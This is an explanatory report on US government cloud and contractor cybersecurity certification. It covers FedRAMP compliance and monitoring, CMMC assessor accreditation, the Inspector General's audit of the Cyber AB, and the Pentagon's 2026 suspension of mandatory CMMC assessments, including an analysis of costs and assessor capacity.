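OMB has required agencies to use FedRAMP since 2011, but 15 of the 24 agencies in GAO's 2019 survey said they did not always use it. One of the 15 used 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorization, and the other 14 used 157 in total.

Nine agencies, including the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told OMB that they were still using unauthorized services in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023. VA and the Treasury were not among the nine but told GAO that they had also used such services, so the count may be incomplete. Officials explained that some services met specialized needs and others were in use before FedRAMP existed.

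GAO partly blamed OMB for not monitoring compliance well enough. FedRAMP can set rules for agencies but does not enforce them. According to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies*, enforcement is the job of OMB, GAO and the inspectors general, who are agencies' internal watchdogs. A March 2026 report from the inspectors general's council described many cases of agencies failing to meet their responsibilities for cloud services.

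Agencies can sometimes buy a service before it has FedRAMP certification. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reported that a vendor can win a VA cloud contract without certification. Under VA's *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), providers should be ready to supply security and privacy documents after the award, so that VA can decide whether to let the service operate. M-24-15 discourages agencies from making certification a condition of award unless enough certified vendors can compete. Such a condition could exclude new companies from a market the programme is meant to open.

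### Keeping an old review usable

An assessment describes a service at one point in time. The provider may change its software the next day, and attackers may find new weaknesses in unchanged code. Continuous monitoring, which means regular checking and reporting, lets agencies keep relying on the original review.

Under the 2026 rules, providers must submit a report every quarter and notify customers of significant changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Their search for weaknesses must also go beyond the monthly scans that many people called "continuous monitoring". FedRAMP now calls the provider's duties "Ongoing Certification", and a provider that neglects them can lose its certification. The assessor returns for the annual assessment.

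FedRAMP used to require providers to get approval before making a significant change. In 2023 an industry group, the Business Software Alliance, complained that this took 4 to 12 months. A provider could wait most of a year to install a better security tool. M-24-15 told FedRAMP to review a provider's overall process for managing changes and let the provider make individual changes without advance approval. Agencies get updated products sooner, but they may learn about a harmful change only after it has happened.

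Each agency then needs someone to read the reports. The rules say agencies "should" review each quarterly report and name a senior official to represent them at quarterly review meetings. They *must* notify FedRAMP if the information raises concerns serious enough that they would probably withdraw their ATO, but this duty depends on agencies reading the reports, which the rules only recommend.

The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, wrote in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the services they used and relied on other agencies to sponsor and monitor them. In June 2026, GAO recommended that the State Department, VA and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring, according to Edwards (2026), in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*.

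FedRAMP can also reopen an old review. With the FedRAMP Board's approval, it can form a group of government experts to examine a service and recommend changes that the provider must make to keep its certification. Such a review is useful when routine reports no longer give enough confidence in a service, but FedRAMP could not do this often for hundreds of services.

### Where the Pentagon asks for more

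The Pentagon accepts FedRAMP reviews only for its less sensitive information. It has its own impact levels, numbered differently from FedRAMP's classes. A FedRAMP Moderate review is generally enough for level 2, which covers public and other low-sensitivity information. Level 4 covers CUI, and level 5 covers more sensitive CUI and some national security systems. At both levels, the provider must meet extra requirements and get a separate provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency.

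The DoD Cyber Exchange, a Pentagon cybersecurity website, lists the results. Microsoft's Azure DoD has a provisional authorization at level 5, but the Pentagon has suspended the authorization of IBM's SmartCloud for Government at the same level. Some other products have permission only for testing. Pentagon offices can reuse a provisional authorization, so one review can still serve many offices within the department, but a provider that serves both civilian and military customers must go through two reviews.

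Under the Pentagon's contracting rules, a contractor that keeps controlled unclassified information in an outside cloud must use a service with security equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. A service with FedRAMP Moderate approval qualifies. For other services, a Pentagon memo of December 2023 defined equivalency and required a FedRAMP-recognized assessor to confirm that the service met every requirement in the baseline.

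Equivalency was harder to achieve than ordinary FedRAMP approval in one respect. On the traditional track, a service could win approval with known weaknesses if it had a plan to fix them, but the equivalency memo required the provider to fix every weakness the assessor found and the assessor to confirm the fixes.

Equivalency also allows less sharing. The provider gives its evidence to each contractor, which must check it and approve the service for its own use without a FedRAMP decision to rely on. Because the memo predates 20x, it gives contractors no way to compare a 20x Class C assessment with the Moderate baseline.

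### When the shared review is wrong

When agencies share one review, they can also share its mistakes. Suppose a full review has a 20% chance of missing a particular serious flaw. If ten agencies each did a fully independent review, two would miss the flaw on average, but the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. If they all relied on one review and did no further checks, that chance would be 20%.

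On average, the same number of agencies miss the flaw in both cases. But with separate reviews, at least one agency almost certainly finds it and can warn the others.

Short reviews by each agency restore some of this protection. If each of the ten agencies had a 10% chance of noticing the flaw in the shared package, the chance that everyone missed it would fall from 20% to about 7%. The benefit is probably smaller than that, because all ten would read the same documents and could make the same mistake. A central review could also be better than most agencies' own reviews, so ten separate reviews are not necessarily safer.

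Errors can spread beyond the service that FedRAMP reviewed. Many cloud products run on another company's infrastructure, and M-24-15 extends the presumption of adequacy to an assessment when it becomes part of another service's review. A mistake about the infrastructure can therefore carry over to products built on it, even if their own assessors did careful work.

Sharing also helps correct mistakes. An agency that finds a package deficient must tell FedRAMP, and FedRAMP must tell affected agencies when it learns of a significant vulnerability. But removing a widely used service would disrupt many agencies at once, so a mistaken approval is hard to reverse. Wide use can also influence the original decision, as it did with Microsoft's GCC High.

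## How are CMMC assessors accredited and supervised?

CMMC gives private assessors more authority than FedRAMP does, because a C3PAO issues the certificate itself. The Pentagon tries to make this safe by vetting the firms and their staff before they start work, and it keeps the power to overrule them later.

The rules are in part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in December 2024. They stayed in force after the Pentagon suspended mandatory outside assessments in July 2026. During the suspension, the department relies on self-assessments and its own evaluations, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

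### The three levels

The online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), defines three levels. Level 2 comes in two forms.

| Level | Information on the contractor's systems | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Less sensitive CUI | 110 | The contractor, every three years |
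| 2, certified | More sensitive CUI | 110 | A C3PAO, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for the highest-priority programmes | The same 110, plus 24 more | The Pentagon, every three years |

At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. A contractor seeking Level 3 must first get a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO, a private assessment firm. The government's assessors then build on that firm's work, though they may recheck any of the 110 Level 2 requirements.

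Managers of defense programmes choose the level for each contract. Their choice between the two forms of Level 2 matters to contractors, who have to hire a C3PAO for only one of them. Official descriptions of what separates the two forms differ. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the CUI is defense-related, while the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) bases it on whether the CUI is critical to national security, which sounds like a smaller category.

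### Who does what

Two Pentagon offices handle the government's role in CMMC assessment, according to eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*. The CMMC programme office, under the department's chief information officer, writes the requirements for assessment, accreditation and training. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) carries out the government's own assessments, which cover Level 3 contractors, the Cyber AB and every firm that wants to become a C3PAO.

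The Cyber AB decides which firms may work as C3PAOs and publishes a list of them. It also enforces a code of conduct and settles appeals that a C3PAO could not resolve. GAO reports that the Cyber AB had authorized 92 firms by December 2025.

A different organization trains, tests and certifies the individual assessors. The Cyber AB originally did this through a subsidiary. In December 2025 it transferred the job to ISACA, a professional association that already certified IT auditors, and ISACA has since announced that the handover is complete. The rule requires the Cyber AB to ensure that the certifying organization meets ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for certifying people, so before the transfer the Cyber AB was responsible for checking its own subsidiary.

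### The Cyber AB's mandate

The Cyber AB was founded in January 2020 and exists only for CMMC. It signed a memorandum with the Pentagon that March and, in November, a contract that can run for up to ten and a half years. The contract is "no-cost", so the Pentagon does not pay for the work. The Cyber AB gets at least some of its income from the firms it supervises, which pay it an application fee and an activation fee.

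The Cyber AB is the only body that accredits CMMC assessment firms, so a firm it rejects cannot look for a more lenient accreditor. This helps keep standards consistent, but it also leaves the Pentagon with no alternative if the Cyber AB does poor work.

The Pentagon keeps several powers over the Cyber AB. Under eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body*, the programme office must approve the Cyber AB's requirements for authorizing and accrediting firms, as well as its policies on conflicts of interest, conduct and ethics before they take effect. The Cyber AB must show the programme office any plan for raising revenue. It must also inform the Pentagon in writing within 72 hours of opening a misconduct investigation and report the outcome within 15 business days of finishing.

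The Cyber AB's directors and staff undergo government background investigations, and DIBCAC assesses its network every three years. The Cyber AB would lose its role if the Pentagon found that foreign ownership or influence disqualified it. The programme office may also review the Cyber AB's decisions and investigate claims that a conflict of interest affected them.

Most of these powers depend on someone at the Pentagon noticing a problem. The programme office can review an authorization but is not required to check each one, and its officials told the inspector general that they did not review the authorization records for accuracy and completeness.

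### How a firm becomes a C3PAO

A firm first applies to the Cyber AB and pays the fee. The business-data company Dun & Bradstreet then scores the applicant on up to 15 risk factors, according to the Cyber AB's *Frequently asked questions*. The Cyber AB looks at whether the firm is financially stable and can pay its debts. The programme office separately checks the people associated with the firm, and has used an outside company whose AI tools search watchlists and news reports for links to foreign adversaries, financial crime or cybersecurity fraud.

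The firm must then pass a review of its foreign ownership. It declares its foreign interests on a standard form, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency assesses the risk, and the programme office decides whether the firm is eligible. The firm cannot go on to DIBCAC's assessment without a favorable decision. It must report later changes within 15 business days, and a disqualifying result ends its authorization. FedRAMP also requires such reports, but its recognition rules don't include a similar eligibility decision.

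DIBCAC then assesses the firm's own network against the same 110 requirements that the firm will later apply to contractors. Anyone who stole the detailed evidence a C3PAO collects would learn where its clients' defenses are weak. The firm must meet every requirement to pass, while a contractor can sometimes pass with a plan to fix unmet ones later.

In December 2022, DIBCAC told a firm applying to assess other companies' security that it had failed 23 of the 110 requirements. The firm had never carried out the risk assessments that the requirements call for.

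Passing DIBCAC's assessment shows that a firm can protect information, but it is weaker evidence that the firm can find faults in someone else's network. The programme relies mainly on certifying individual assessors for the latter.

Once the firm has also provided proof of insurance, an appeals process, a signed agreement and qualified staff, the Cyber AB authorizes it. The firm can then assess contractors and issue certificates.

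### Authorized first, accredited later

In CMMC, "authorized" is an interim status for a firm that has met every condition for its role except accreditation under the ISO/IEC standard. FedRAMP, by contrast, requires accreditation first.

The eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires a C3PAO to meet ISO/IEC 17020 within 27 months of its authorization. A firm authorized in January 2025 would have until April 2027. It could issue three-year certificates before any accreditor had confirmed that it met the standard.

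The Cyber AB's undated FAQ page instead counts the 27 months from when the Cyber AB completes its own accreditation under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. If that happened in December 2026, the same firm would have until March 2029. The regulation should prevail over an FAQ page, but firms that rely on the page could misjudge their deadline by almost two years.

The Cyber AB missed its original contract deadline of April 30, 2023 for achieving ISO/IEC 17011 accreditation. In November 2023 the Pentagon changed the contract to allow 24 months from the start of the revised CMMC programme, making the new deadline December 2026 at the earliest. The Cyber AB could keep authorizing firms while it worked toward accreditation.

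Starting this way let the Pentagon build a supply of assessors before the whole accreditation system was ready. As a result, the first C3PAOs began work under an accreditor that had not yet passed the peer assessment of its competence.

### The assessors themselves

An individual begins as a CMMC Certified Professional, who can advise contractors or help on an assessment under supervision. The next step is CMMC Certified Assessor, for which eCFR's *§ 170.11 CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* requires three years of cybersecurity experience, one year of assessment or audit experience, a recognized professional qualification, training and exams. A lead assessor needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. Certification lasts three years.

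Everyone at the C3PAO who takes part in certification assessments must also complete a Tier 3 background investigation. The investigation uses the same questionnaire used for national security positions and ends with a decision on whether the person is eligible for sensitive work, but it does not grant a security clearance. The Pentagon decides what counts as equivalent for anyone who can't have a Tier 3 investigation.

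Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors. A lead assessor and one other examine the contractor. A third, who cannot be on that team, observes their work and checks the results before the assessment firm submits them. Unlike a full FedRAMP team, the assessors do not have to include a penetration tester.

Assessors may handle assessment information only on equipment that the C3PAO provides and that DIBCAC's assessment covered. They can examine evidence on the contractor's own systems, but they can't keep notes on a personal laptop.

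### A Level 2 assessment, step by step

Suppose a small manufacturer makes parts for a Navy contract and receives technical drawings that count as CUI. Before the assessment, it must define the scope, which is the set of equipment that the C3PAO will consider. The rule treats different equipment differently:

- The server that stores the drawings must meet all 110 requirements.
- The firewall that protects the server must meet the requirements relevant to what it does.
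- Office laptops might be able to open the drawings although company policy forbids it. The assessor reads how the security plan deals with them and can make a limited check if something looks wrong. This check must not materially add to the time or cost.
- A computer-controlled milling machine may be impossible to secure fully. The assessor only reviews how the security plan manages the risk.
- A payroll system cut off from the drawings is out of scope, but the company must be ready to explain why.

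Good scoping means a company does not have to secure its whole business to the standard that the drawings require. It also leaves a gap, because if an engineer once copied a drawing to the payroll system, the assessor may never look there.

If a manufacturer stores its drawings in a cloud service with FedRAMP Moderate approval, the C3PAO can rely on the FedRAMP review for the provider's security. An error in that review could then carry over into the CMMC certificate.

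The C3PAO's team next examines documents, interviews staff and tests systems. NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-171A, breaks the 110 requirements into 320 objectives, and a company meets a requirement only if it meets every objective that applies. For example, one requirement is to disable accounts after a defined period of inactivity. A company that disables inactive accounts whenever someone notices them would fail this requirement, because it hasn't defined the period.

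The company can offer more evidence on a failed requirement during the assessment and for 10 business days afterwards, as long as the C3PAO hasn't delivered its final report. This helps a company that had the right safeguard in place but brought the wrong document.

### Passing with gaps

A perfect score is 110, and requirements carry different weights. A contractor that scores at least 88 may receive a conditional certificate and fix the remaining gaps later. Those gaps can't include any basic Level 1 requirement or, with an exception for encryption, any requirement worth three or five points. *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2025) describes these limits for self-assessments, but the rule also applies them to C3PAO assessments. A contractor could therefore have up to 22 one-point gaps and still be eligible for a contract.

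The contractor has 180 days to close the gaps, and a C3PAO must confirm that they are closed. Otherwise the conditional status expires, and the contractor cannot win new work that requires the certificate. The Pentagon can also use its usual contractual remedies on current work.

The certificate lasts three years, counted from the date of any conditional status, so taking longer to close the gaps does not extend it. The C3PAO records the result in a Pentagon database, which passes it to the system that contracting officers consult. Contracting officers may not award a contract without both a passing result and the company's affirmation, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

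The contractor keeps its evidence for six years and gives the C3PAO a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file. If the Pentagon later questions the certificate, it can recompute the hashes to see whether anyone has altered the files. The hashes can't show whether the original evidence was truthful.

### Appeals and second looks

A contractor that disagrees with the result appeals first to the C3PAO, where the quality reviewer manages the appeal. Either side can then take the case to the Cyber AB for a final decision. Contractors and C3PAOs have only 21 days to appeal DIBCAC's assessments of them, and a review team within DIBCAC considers the appeal.

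The Pentagon can also reopen a result that nobody has appealed. A C3PAO's certificate is enough to make a contractor eligible, but the programme office must investigate signs that the certificate is unsound, including tips from anyone who knows how the contractor handles security. The office can send DIBCAC to reassess the contractor, and DIBCAC's findings override the certificate.

### The inspector general's audit

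In January 2025, the DoD Inspector General reported that the Pentagon had not made sure the authorization process worked. The auditors examined 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 21, 2023, and watched DIBCAC assess three candidate firms.

At the time, a firm had to meet 12 requirements. The Cyber AB was responsible for ten:

- an application
- an application fee
- a background check on the firm
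- a foreign-ownership review
- an interview
- a signed agreement and code of conduct
- an activation fee
- proof of insurance
- an appeals process
- a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, either on staff or under contract

The programme office ran its own background check, and DIBCAC assessed the firm's network.

The auditors concluded that officials had ensured 10 of the 12. The two exceptions were the signed documents and the qualified staff.

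The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct for two of the 11 firms. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing when the organization replaced its computer system in June 2022. The auditors said that without these documents, the Cyber AB could not enforce the code by ending a firm's authorization.

The Cyber AB had not verified that the quality control leads at four firms were certified. Its chief executive said the organisation had not strictly enforced this requirement because it did not think the job needed technical skills. Programme officials said they had told the Cyber AB about the requirement, but they had never put it in writing.

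The Cyber AB had not adequately checked the staff of any of the 11 firms. When a firm said that an assessor or quality lead was an employee, the Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. The address might still have worked after the person left, and it did not show the person's job. The Cyber AB relied on this check for seven assessors and ten quality leads. It checked people under contract better, by reading their contracts.

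DIBCAC also made mistakes, according to the auditors. The auditors agreed with all its findings on one candidate firm and all but one on each of the other two. Both disagreements concerned the requirement on inactive accounts. One firm had not defined a period of inactivity, and DIBCAC's assessors passed it because it had only two employees. The other had a rule for individual accounts but none for group accounts, which several people share. Since a candidate must meet every requirement, the auditors said both firms should have failed. DIBCAC's parent agency accepted this for the first firm. It disputed the second, saying the firm's cloud system did not allow group accounts, but gave the auditors no documents to prove this.

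The sample was small, and the auditors did not design it to represent all 48 firms. But the weak staff check probably affected many of the others, because it was the Cyber AB's normal method. The audit covered how firms became authorized, not whether they assessed contractors well. The firms it examined were authorized before the current rule took effect, and the programme office said that all of them would need reauthorization before starting assessments under that rule.

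### The recommendations and replies

The inspector general made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with each only in part. "Resolved" in the table means officials had proposed an adequate fix but had not yet shown that it was complete.

| Recommendation | Pentagon's reply | Status in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Create a quality check covering the whole authorization process | ISO/IEC 17011 and oversight of the contract already serve this purpose | Unresolved |
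| Confirm that every C3PAO has signed the agreement and code | The Cyber AB now has the documents | Resolved |
| Set a formal certification requirement for quality leads | The new rule requires a certified assessor in this role | Closed |
| Check the certification of every current quality lead | Reauthorization will include this check | Resolved |
| Use employment records to verify staff | The Pentagon can't require firms to employ them permanently | Unresolved |
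| Apply the same check to firms already authorized | Same reply | Unresolved |
| Recheck all requirements when renewing an authorization | Renewal will follow the same process as the first authorization | Resolved |
| Make firms report changes immediately | The Pentagon will amend the Cyber AB's contract | Resolved |
| Clarify that the inactive-account requirement covers group accounts | NIST's wording already covers them | Unresolved |
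| Retest that requirement at every authorized C3PAO | DIBCAC will review 25% of its C3PAO assessments from the past two years | Unresolved |

The reply about employment records did not address the inspector general's request. The inspector general had asked the Cyber AB to confirm that people worked where the firm said they did, and the Cyber AB could do that without requiring anyone to have a permanent job.

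The disagreement about a quality check is more important. The Pentagon wanted to rely on ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, to keep the Cyber AB's work sound. But the standard doesn't cover the programme office's background checks or DIBCAC's assessments, and the Cyber AB had until at least December 2026 to comply with it. DIBCAC told the auditors that it planned to have an independent official review a sample of its C3PAO assessments, which would address part of the problem.

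The auditors also looked into three complaints to the Pentagon's hotline. They confirmed that DIBCAC had no formal appeals process until November 2023 and that the Cyber AB had missed its original accreditation deadline. They found no evidence for the third, that DIBCAC had told a candidate to download restricted documents about its cloud provider.

### How the chain compares with FedRAMP's

CMMC checks an assessment firm's ownership, staff and network more closely than FedRAMP does before letting it conduct assessments, but FedRAMP checks more of the firm's output because it reviews each service's package before certifying the service. The Pentagon would struggle to do a similar review for CMMC because it relies on about 200,000 companies, although not all of them need a C3PAO.

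| | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2, with outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation | At least a year before FedRAMP considers the firm | Within 27 months after authorization |
| Final approval of the firm | FedRAMP | Cyber AB, after the Pentagon's checks |
| Main test of the firm | A team exercise in a simulated cloud system | DIBCAC's assessment of the firm's own network |
| Foreign ownership | The firm reports it every year | The Pentagon decides whether the firm is eligible |
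| Routine supervision | A2LA, every year | Cyber AB, at least every two years once accredited; DIBCAC reassesses the network every three years |
| Government review of results | Before each certification | When something casts doubt on a certificate |

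## Why did the Pentagon suspend mandatory CMMC assessments in 2026?

The Pentagon gave three main reasons for suspending mandatory C3PAO assessments: certification cost too much, assessors were scarce, and small companies were leaving defense work. The evidence only partly supports these reasons. Most of the cost comes from security requirements that the suspension left in force. Assessors had spare capacity in mid-2026, though there were far too few of them to handle the programme at full size. Officials published little evidence that companies were leaving.

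### From the contract rule to the suspension

CMMC's assessment rules had little force until November 10, 2025, when the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) allowed the Pentagon to write them into contracts. For the first three years, programme managers could choose which contracts to include. After that, CMMC would cover every contractor that handles nonpublic contract information or CUI on its own systems, except in purchases solely of off-the-shelf products.

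The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four yearly phases, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Phase 1 relied on self-assessment. Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, would have required a C3PAO assessment for many contracts involving CUI. Government assessments for Level 3 would follow in November 2027, and CMMC would reach all covered contracts in November 2028.

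Some companies faced the requirement early. CSIS reports that some Pentagon offices asked for C3PAO assessments in 2026 solicitations. Large contractors also demanded Level 2 from small suppliers that did not handle CUI, in case they needed to later. The Pentagon had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1.

In March 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon had not planned for a shortage of assessors. The department's planning documents contained six of the seven elements GAO looked for in a complete strategy. They only partly addressed the seventh, outside factors that could derail the programme, such as too few assessors, companies quitting defense work over the cost, and changes to the NIST standard. Officials said that these factors were outside their control and that they had not known they needed to document them.

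Pentagon officials planned to rely on waivers if something went wrong. GAO objected that waivers would not add assessors, and that granting many waivers would defeat the purpose of checking contractors. Pentagon policy also advised against waivers for work that only contractors cleared for classified information could do. Those contractors' suppliers would still need certificates even if no assessor was available. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks.

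Four months later, on July 13, Pentagon chief information officer Kirsten Davies instead suspended the transition to Phase 2 and all later milestones. A second memo, from acquisition chief Michael Duffey, told officials to remove C3PAO and Level 3 requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Officials had to amend solicitations as soon as practicable, and contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

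The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the official announcement, kept the self-assessments of Phase 1 and promised some government-led assessments. Contractors that handle CUI must still meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 because a separate contract clause imposes them. A manufacturer with Navy drawings therefore had to meet the same security requirements after the suspension as before, but no longer needed a C3PAO to confirm that it did.

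### The official reasons

Davies's memo called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly, according to Ramish and Prince's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026). The memo also cited prohibitive costs and severe shortages of assessors, as quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. Davies said there were too few assessors to do the necessary work by November, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Duffey said the pause would stop CMMC from forcing companies out of the market.

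The Pentagon later gave the Cyber AB a somewhat different list of reasons. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post from the cybersecurity company Hive Systems, lists five, including unclear definitions of CUI, outdated standards and too much focus on compliance. These complaints concern what the programme checks, so hiring more assessors would not resolve them.

The suspension also fit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's wider effort to buy weapons faster and attract new suppliers. That effort gave officials a reason to act before November, because companies that wanted to bid on Phase 2 contracts would have had to pay for certification first.

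Evidence that companies were leaving is limited. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) said the pressure had caused many firms to leave defense work or consider leaving, and the Pentagon cited SBA's reports when it announced the suspension. Neither agency said in its announcement how many had left. Some companies may have left because they could not afford to meet the security requirements, rather than because of the assessments. The suspension would help those companies only if they planned to fall short of the requirements and expected nobody to check.

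### Cost of security and cost of assessment

SBA estimated that total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs a third-party assessment. According to GAO, the Pentagon's estimates for assessments range from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. SBA's figure is about five times the Pentagon's highest, but it covers total compliance costs, while the Pentagon's estimates are for assessments.

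SBA counted the whole cost of complying, while the Pentagon counted only the cost of the assessment. The Pentagon left out new systems, security staff and network repairs because it assumed that companies already met the requirements, which have applied to contractors with CUI since 2017. CSIS notes that repairing a weak network can cost more than the assessment.

SBA also estimated the cost for a small firm that assesses itself. Together with the Pentagon's figures for a first Level 2 assessment, this gives a rough idea of how much of the total comes from the outside check:

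| Estimate for a small company | Amount | Share of SBA's total |
|---|---:|---:|
| SBA: all compliance costs, with a third-party assessment | $593,800 | 100% |
| SBA: all compliance costs, with a self-assessment | $388,600 | 65% |
| Difference between the two SBA figures | $205,200 | 35% |
| Pentagon: C3PAO assessment and affirmation, including the company's own preparation | about $102,000 | 17% |
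| Pentagon: the part paid to the C3PAO | about $31,000 | 5% |

The assessment accounts for roughly 5% to 35% of SBA's total, depending on what one counts as part of it. The percentages are approximate because the two agencies used different methods. Even at 35%, the company still pays nearly two-thirds of the cost after the suspension.

SBA's release does not explain the $205,200 difference, which is about twice the Pentagon's estimate for the entire assessment. Some of it may go to consultants and mock assessments. The Cyber AB (2026), which had to pass a government assessment of its own network, listed a mock assessment among its main expenses, along with an outside security provider, Microsoft's GCC High and a lot of paperwork. The provider and the software help protect information, so a company would probably need something similar even if it assessed itself.

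A company might also spend less on security if it knows no outside assessor will check its protections. The suspension would then save it more than the assessor's fee, but the extra savings would come from weaker protection.

Timing makes the cost harder for small companies to bear. A company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it earns anything from the Pentagon. An established contractor may already have a compliant network, and may be able to charge some of the expense to the government if it has a cost-reimbursement contract. Companies with fixed-price contracts have to build the cost into future bids.

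CSIS therefore suggests ten-year government loans, with forgiveness for companies that perform well. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. The Pentagon could also stop large contractors from demanding Level 2 when a supplier needs only Level 1, which would save that supplier much more than a cheaper assessment would.

### Were there enough assessors?

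Officials compared roughly 100 assessors with roughly 100,000 companies. The comparison is misleading because the 100 were assessment firms (C3PAOs), each of which employs or contracts with several assessors. By August 2026, the Cyber AB counted over 110 firms and over 1,100 certified assessors, up from 92 and 633 the previous December.

The number of companies that would eventually need a C3PAO certificate is less certain. The 100,000 figure comes from the Pentagon, as reported in *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026), an article critical of the suspension. The SBA's figure is more than 120,000 small businesses, but it may include companies that could assess themselves.

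If 100,000 companies needed a certificate every three years, C3PAOs would have to complete about 33,000 assessments a year, or 2,800 a month. Each assessment takes three certified assessors, including one who checks quality, so 1,100 assessors could form about 370 teams. Each team would have to finish about 90 assessments a year, or one every two to three working days. This estimate is rough because the quality reviewer has less to do than the others and some assessors may work part-time.

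McLaughlin and Rishikof collected the monthly numbers of new certificates from the Cyber AB's public meetings:

| Monthly rate | Certificates a month | Companies certified in three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual, November 2025 | 123 | about 4,400 |
| Actual, June 2026 | 279 | about 10,000 |
| Possible by June 2026 if assessors worked at half capacity | just over 400 | about 14,400 |
| Needed for 100,000 companies | about 2,800 | 100,000 |

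At full capacity, assessors could have certified only about 29,000 companies in three years. That would not be enough even if actual demand were half the Pentagon's estimate.

But not all the companies would have needed certificates in November 2026, because Phase 2 would have applied to new contracts first, and CMMC would not have reached every covered contract for another two years. The Pentagon had projected about 500 certificates in the first year of Phase 1, and C3PAOs issued 1,666 in the first eight months. McLaughlin and Rishikof calculate that C3PAOs could have issued 2,939 while working at half capacity, and conclude that the assessors had too few customers.

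Their figures show that there were enough assessors to meet demand when most companies did not yet need a certificate. They can't show whether there would have been enough once the deadline arrived. Many companies might have put off the expense until a contract required it and then all tried to book assessments at once. In May 2026, experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors.

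The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, which was possible if recruitment continued at the same pace. The number of certified assessors grew by about 74% between December 2025 and August 2026. At that rate it would reach about 7,000 by November 2028, and each team of three would have to do only about 14 assessments a year. But growth that fast rarely lasts three years, and people had joined partly because the Pentagon had promised them work from November 2026. The suspension removed that incentive, so it could worsen the shortage that officials gave as a reason for it.

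The capacity figures are a good reason to slow or narrow Phase 2, but they do not show that the Pentagon had to remove C3PAO requirements from contracts that already contained them.

### The Cyber AB's reply

The Cyber AB answered the Pentagon on August 14. It argued that the department could rely on self-assessment, government inspection or third-party certification. It said self-assessment had already failed and the government could not build a large enough inspection force. About 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025. Around 80% of C3PAOs were themselves small businesses, and they had met the same 110 requirements.

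The Cyber AB depends on the programme for its existence, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The C3PAOs are also unusual among small businesses because they sell cybersecurity expertise. A machine shop with no security staff would find the requirements much harder to meet.

The Cyber AB conceded that changes to certification would not "drastically reduce costs", because most of the expense lies in meeting the NIST requirements. It suggested tax credits, grants or a secure computing environment run by the government or a large contractor, where small suppliers could work with CUI without building their own. It also proposed several ways to make assessments cheaper:

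- **Smaller teams.** Two certified assessors could handle a simple assessment instead of three, with one examining the company and the other checking quality. If every assessment used two people, the same workforce could form 50% more teams.
- **Faster background checks.** Commercial checks could replace the government's Tier 3 investigations, which take several months and delay new assessors. The Cyber AB pointed out that FedRAMP does not require these investigations for assessments at the Low and Moderate levels.
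- **"Delta" assessments.** An assessor would examine only what had changed. At present, a company that makes a significant change to a certified network has to pay for a complete new assessment. A manufacturer might put off a useful security upgrade to avoid that cost.
- **Credit for other certificates.** If another accredited assessor had already checked a requirement, the C3PAO would not check it again. The Pentagon would publish a guide showing which requirements overlap.

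The Cyber AB also wanted to reduce the burden on companies that monitor their security continuously, and to explore how AI tools could help assessors. It interprets the CMMC rule as currently requiring most assessment work to be manual. Even with AI tools, the Cyber AB would leave the final decision to a person.

Some of these changes would also weaken safeguards. With a two-person team, only one person would examine the company, without a colleague who might notice a mistake. Delta assessments depend on the company reporting its changes accurately and on the assessor recognizing when a small change affects the rest of the network. Giving credit for other certificates would carry any mistakes in those earlier assessments into CMMC.

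The Cyber AB warned that the assessment industry would not survive another long wait for new rules. It asked the Pentagon to let assessments continue in the meantime and to preserve the value of existing certificates. Otherwise, companies that had prepared early would have paid for something their competitors no longer needed.

### The case against the suspension

McLaughlin and Rishikof accept that small companies face a real burden, but argue that the Pentagon used the wrong legal process. CMMC rests on two regulations that the Pentagon adopted after public comment, and an agency must generally go through the same process to change such regulations.

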